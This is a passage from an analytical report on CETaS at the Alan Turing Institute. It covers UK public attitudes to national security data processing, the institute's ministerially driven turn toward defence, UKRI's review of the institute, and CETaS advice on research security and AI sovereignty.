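Janjeva and colleagues also suggested regular surveys of what the public finds intrusive, and CETaS ran one itself. *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) combined a national survey with a citizens' panel of 33 people. The polling company Savanta's page on the survey, *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025), lists the Alan Turing Institute as the client and mentions no government body. Savanta interviewed 3,035 adults online in October and November 2024, along with a separate sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24.

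Seventy-nine per cent of respondents supported national security agencies collecting and processing personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime. Support was much lower for other purposes, according to Biometric Update's *8 in 10 Brits support biometrics, personal data collection for national security*.

| Purpose of using personal data | Support |
|---|---|
| Investigating terrorism and serious crime | 79% |
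| Detecting foreign spies | 75% |
| Shaping the agencies' long-term strategy | 52% |
| Creating tools to predict future behaviour | 42% |
| Sharing with commercial organisations | 28% |

While 42 per cent supported using personal data to train a predictive tool, 28 per cent opposed it and about three in ten took neither side. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports that only one in ten supported such tools, a finding it attributes to Marion Oswald, one of the study's authors. That figure might count only strong support, or come from a different question, but it can't be the same measure as the 42 per cent.

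The wording probably helped to produce the 79 per cent, since the question mentions terrorism and few people object to catching terrorists. The drop of 51 points between the first and last rows suggests that respondents were judging the purpose at least as much as the processing. The questions about particular kinds of data, such as private messages and medical records, concerned a "person of interest" to the security services or police. Most people in a bulk dataset are not of interest to either, so being happy for MI5 to read a suspect's messages does not mean agreeing to a search of two million travellers.

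No civil liberties group is known to have polled the British public on similar questions, though such a poll would be a useful comparison. For a fair test, pollsters would need to ask about people whom nobody suspects and tell respondents how many of them the software was likely to flag by mistake.

Support also varied between groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, 49 per cent supported the agencies processing public social media posts, compared with 61 per cent of those over 55. Vulnerable adults were less supportive than others.

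Powell and colleagues found that the public does not regard automated processing as inherently less intrusive than processing by a person, a question that had divided the lawyers in 2023. People cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy. The argument that a mass search is acceptable because only a computer processed the data may therefore persuade an agency's lawyers more easily than the public.

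### The 2025 Showcase and the Commissioner

CETaS published the study on 29 April 2025 to coincide with its 2025 Showcase. Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, chaired the panel where the researchers presented it. He warned that AI could bring far more people within the reach of an investigation, with consequences for privacy and proportionality. Twelve days earlier, his office, IPCO, had published the aid, which was guidance based on another CETaS study.

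In the same survey, 61 per cent said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all, and 7 per cent said they understood it a lot, Computer Weekly reports. Only 15 per cent were completely aware that agencies collect information about people without their knowledge, according to Carter's *79% Support Personal Data Being Processed to Investigate Crime*. Much of the support in the survey therefore came from people who said they had little understanding of the agencies' work.

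Powell and colleagues conclude that telling the public about the existing oversight system would probably increase trust significantly. The conclusion is convenient for IPCO, a large part of that system, and it may be right. But Computer Weekly also reports that people became more concerned when they learned what the agencies do, such as collecting facial recognition data. Telling people that judges approve warrants might reassure them, but an honest public campaign would also have to explain what the warrants allow, which might worry them.

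Leveson welcomed the research, but he was already speaking in public more often. In its spring newsletter, IPCO (2025) lists a podcast with the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg, a lecture at the Reform Club in London and a talk to students at King's College London. All three took place in roughly the three months before the study came out or just as it did, so the study is unlikely to have prompted them. Their audiences also probably knew more about surveillance law than most of the people Savanta interviewed.

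## The Turing's turn to defence and CETaS's advice to ministers, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, about two months after CETaS published its survey, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, the chair of the Turing's trustees, telling the institute to change direction. Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, quotes Kyle asking the Turing to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", the last meaning technologies that Britain can control itself. Kyle also wanted executives who knew the field. He accepted that the institute was independent, but argued that it had to give the public value for money because it relied so heavily on public funding.

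The letter made the Turing's future funding uncertain but did not cut it. According to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, Kyle wrote that the institute "should continue to receive the funding needed" for reforms already under way. Later investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" he had set out, and the government might review the long-term arrangement in 2026, two years into a five-year grant of £100 million.

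Kyle also promised that the government would maintain its security and defence research funding for three years, place more of its defence and security staff inside the institute, and supply "refreshed high-quality research problems". These promises may matter more to CETaS than the threat does. They protect the funding closest to CETaS's subject, but they also give officials a larger part in deciding what Turing researchers work on.

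Ministers may also have had an accounting reason. Britain had just promised its NATO allies to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and security by 2035, of which up to 1.5 percentage points could go on security-related investment. When journalists asked whether money for the Turing would count, Downing Street neither confirmed nor ruled it out, replying that this portion would include investments that make society more resilient.

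### The Turing's reply

Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, gave Kyle most of what he wanted. In their published reply of 15 August, they called it "our duty" to use the institute's abilities to protect the country and promised closer relationships with the security bodies at executive and board level, Times Higher Education reported. Gurr had already set up a senior working group of government officials and Turing staff. But he insisted that defence should not be the "sole focus" and that some health and environmental work would continue, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*.

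Innes announced on 4 September that she was leaving, and Kyle lost the technology job in a reshuffle the same month, but the policy continued. In November, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the government welcomed Gurr's commitment to "doubling down" on defence. Her answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), still described defence and national security as one of three "grand challenges", alongside health and the environment.

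The trustees had meanwhile asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, how the institute could best support the government's ambitions for AI in defence, national security and intelligence. His advice was due in November 2025, but the institute had already announced a programme to defend energy, transport and other critical infrastructure against cyber attacks, and had closed, completed or spun out 78 research projects.

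Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* attributes this transformation to Kyle's letter. The dates suggest that the letter was only part of the cause. Mark Girolami, the Turing's chief scientist, had said in April that just 22 of its 104 projects would continue, so the institute had decided on cuts of about this size three months before Kyle wrote. His letter probably had more effect on the institute's purpose than on the size of the cuts.

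### UKRI's review and a new chief executive

In 2026 UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* assessed whether the Turing was performing as a national institute should. It found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but rated strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". Its main recommendation was a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", which went further than Baroness Lloyd's three grand challenges.

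UKRI also wanted clearer priorities, stronger governance, a framework for measuring value for money, and seats on the board for important stakeholders. Those seats could give the security bodies a say in running the institute, depending on who gets them. UKRI also asked the Turing to reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny. This could help the researchers, because scientists with no stake in defence funding would be well placed to object if a client's wishes started to shape the results.

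UKRI, which ran the review and is one of the Turing's funders, calls the review independent. It was independent of the institute's management, but not of UKRI. Charlotte Deane, who leads UKRI's work on AI, said UKRI was prepared to make "difficult changes".

The new chief executive, George Williamson, had the kind of security background Kyle had asked for. He had run His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), which develops specialist tools for national security, and his successor there started on 11 May 2026, according to HMGCC. In October Williamson told the Guardian that "national resilience" would be the institute's main focus, from protecting critical systems to detecting disinformation spread by foreign states (interview summarised in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, Stan, 2026).

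UKRI had given the Turing until September 2026 to produce a plan and a set of "critical success factors", which someone independent would then assess. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that an academic review had found "positive progress" and concluded that the institute was on the right trajectory. The timing suggests this was probably the promised assessment, but the article calls it a midterm review, which is also UKRI's name for the earlier exercise. Either way, the verdict is better than "not yet satisfactory", and the Turing's funding looks safer than it did in the summer of 2025.

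### The argument over who should direct the institute

The government bases its case for influencing the Turing's work on the fact that most of the institute's income is public money. A spokesperson for Kyle's former department said it was "fair that we have some kind of input". Louis Mosley, who heads the British arm of the software company Palantir, supported the turn to defence because he thinks Britain is in an AI arms race. He may be right, but Palantir sells software to the armed forces, so he could be expected to support the change.

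Some critics accepted much of this. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, did not find a defence focus "inherently problematic", but he objected to making defence almost the Turing's only work and to using it as "cover for broader institutional failure". He argued in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) that the country needs a body to give "dispassionate advice" on the ethics of AI. An employee quoted in the same article called a single focus "too narrow" because AI is useful in so many fields.

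Other staff were angrier with their own managers. Ninety-three of them had signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership at the end of 2024. In August 2025 a group complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, alleging misuse of public funds and a "toxic internal culture". They also feared that the institute could collapse if Kyle withdrew the grant, according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. The commission had not yet decided whether it had a role. An article in UnHerd took the complaint less seriously, attributing it to staff whose projects the institute had cut. It cited long-standing criticism that the Turing had little impact on British AI and had failed to prepare the government for major advances.

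The whistleblowers and Kyle agreed that the institute needed new leaders. Whether the Turing was badly run is a separate question from whether a minister should choose its subjects.

### Whether the pressure reaches CETaS

The loss of civilian work affects CETaS's freedom to publish least, because ministers want more work on security. It could still affect the quality of the research. CETaS's studies of privacy and public opinion needed people who understand law and ethics as well as defence. In July 2025 Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, who ran a successful Turing programme on the public sector's use of AI, resigned. If more people like them leave, CETaS will have fewer colleagues to point out when an argument convinces only security officials.

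The whistleblowers alleged a culture of "fear and defensiveness" at the Turing. People who are afraid of their managers are less likely to publish something awkward, but the complaint matters here only if it also applies to CETaS. We can't tell that from an anonymous complaint about the whole institute.

The objection about ministerial direction bears most directly on CETaS. At a staff meeting after Innes resigned, the Turing's leaders allegedly said that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy. CETaS works on security, which ministers want, but it mostly produces policy research, which on this account they don't. It therefore has good reason to show that it is useful, most easily by studying problems that officials have already said they want solved. This could narrow what CETaS publishes even if nobody suppressed a report.

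The visible changes at CETaS are modest. Computer Weekly lists it and two other research centres as part of the security work the Turing planned to build on, and its recruitment advertising includes the new mission statement. CETaS has also continued to advise the government. In a report in April 2026, it warned that Britain could fall behind in AI if the country concentrated on building larger models, and argued that the next advances would come from combining different techniques (described in Horton (2026), *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*).

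So the pressure did not stop CETaS from criticising national strategy. But this is weak evidence of the centre's independence, because no intelligence agency stood to lose a programme over the criticism. A report concluding that MI5 or GCHQ should stop using a particular system would be much stronger evidence.

### The 2025 report on research security

CETaS's report with Cardiff academics on protecting British AI research came out in early 2025, before Kyle wrote his letter, so his intervention cannot explain its advice. Government bodies are publicly known to have commissioned a few CETaS studies, but not this one. The report covers the risk that hostile states will exploit open research by reading it, collaborating on it or recruiting the people who do it. Its recommendations included standard risk reviews before researchers publish work on AI, and closer contact between the security agencies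 and universities.

Suppose a university team trains a program to find tents in satellite photographs, so that aid agencies can count refugees. With different training pictures, the same method might find artillery. A reviewer would ask who could adapt the method, how much effort that would take, and whether they could already do the same thing with published work. The team might then publish the paper in full but withhold the code, or share it only with aid agencies that ask for it.

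The case for a standard procedure is that researchers now have to make such judgements alone. They rarely know what a foreign intelligence service is looking for, whereas the agencies do. The two recommendations belong together because, without some briefing from the agencies on real threats, a review could easily become a form that everyone fills in the same way.

There are serious objections, however. AI research moves fast, and a British team that waits two months for approval may find that a team abroad has published the same result, in which case the delay protected nothing. Reviewers may also become too cautious, because they tend to be blamed more for what they let through than for what they hold back. Academics could reasonably worry that agencies will start by advising on risk and end up with an informal veto. The report's origins will not reassure them, because the Turing has partnerships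 with MI5 and GCHQ, which would gain from closer access to universities.

CETaS wanted the government to go further than it already had on this subject. Since 2021 an official advice team has helped universities judge the risks of international collaborations, but the universities usually make the decision. Export controls cover some sensitive technology but exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, so most AI researchers can publish without asking anyone. A standard review would add a step where the present system relies mostly on the researcher's judgement.

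It is hard to tell whether anyone has adopted CETaS's recommendation on closer contact. MI5's director general had already briefed the heads of leading universities in April 2024, so further meetings of that kind would not show that anyone was following CETaS's advice. Kyle's promise to place more security staff inside the Turing also brings agencies and researchers together, but only at one institute, which already worked with the agencies.

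Standard reviews would be easier to spot, because funders or universities would need to publish the rules and thousands of researchers would have to follow them. No national scheme of this kind is known to exist, so this recommendation does not pass the test.

### The 2026 roadmap on AI sovereignty

In November 2026 CETaS published a roadmap on AI sovereignty, meaning the UK's ability to keep using AI on its own terms if a foreign government or company withdraws access. That danger had become easier to imagine in June, when the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to the best models of Anthropic, an American AI company. In the roadmap, CETaS asked the government for a British open-weight model and a minister responsible for AI sovereignty.

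A developer makes a model open-weight by releasing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. Britain could get much of this protection by downloading a foreign open-weight model, so the case for a British one has to depend on other benefits, such as knowing what data went into it or having people in the country who can repair and improve it.

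A British model would still depend on whoever owns the computers it runs on. Five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to the government announcement *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*.

Releasing open weights is also in some tension with what CETaS recommended in 2025. Hostile states can download the weights as easily as British hospitals can, so their release is the kind of publication that ought to go through a risk review. A small model well behind the leading ones would probably pass, because it would give an adversary little new. But a weaker model would also be less help to Britain if the country lost access to the strongest foreign systems.

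As with the research security report, no government client for the roadmap is publicly known. But the Turing had its own interest in the subject. About a month before, Williamson had said that the institute could not match the budgets of the big AI companies but could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. On 23 October it advertised a permanent post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000. So CETaS was urging ministers to provide a British model while its parent institute was recruiting someone to work on one. The advice may still be good, but the Turing could gain money and work if ministers took it, so they should get a second opinion from someone who would not benefit.

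The roadmap's aim is much like the government's. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, had already launched Sovereign AI, which she described in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* as combining "the speed of venture" with "the weight of a nation". Her policy was to back British strengths in the parts of the industry where the country could gain leverage over others. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the cost of the government's sovereignty plan at £1.1 billion.

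They differ more over means. Leverage comes from having something that others need and can't easily get elsewhere, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model. Free models could also undercut British companies that hope to sell their own. BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others are helping one start-up, Cosine, design a model that it would train entirely on British infrastructure, according to City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*. However, a free British model could help start-ups that want to build products but can't afford to train a model, which is the use Williamson had in mind.

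The government could meet the request for a minister with a small change. Britain already has a Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Kanishka Narayan, whose October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, came from both the Cabinet Office and the business and science department. It also has an AI Taskforce, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a security adviser for it in September. The government could easily add "sovereignty" to Narayan's title. Giving one minister authority over what the health service, the armed forces and the rest of government buy would be a much bigger change, and other departments would probably resist it.

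By early December the government had had at most five weeks to respond, so silence would not yet amount to a refusal. If ministers do act, it will be hard to tell whose advice they took. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government at the highest level, had also called for a sovereignty plan, warning that Britain could otherwise become merely a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). A new plan in 2027 could partly reflect the council's advice, CETaS's advice, or the memory of losing access to Anthropic's models in June.
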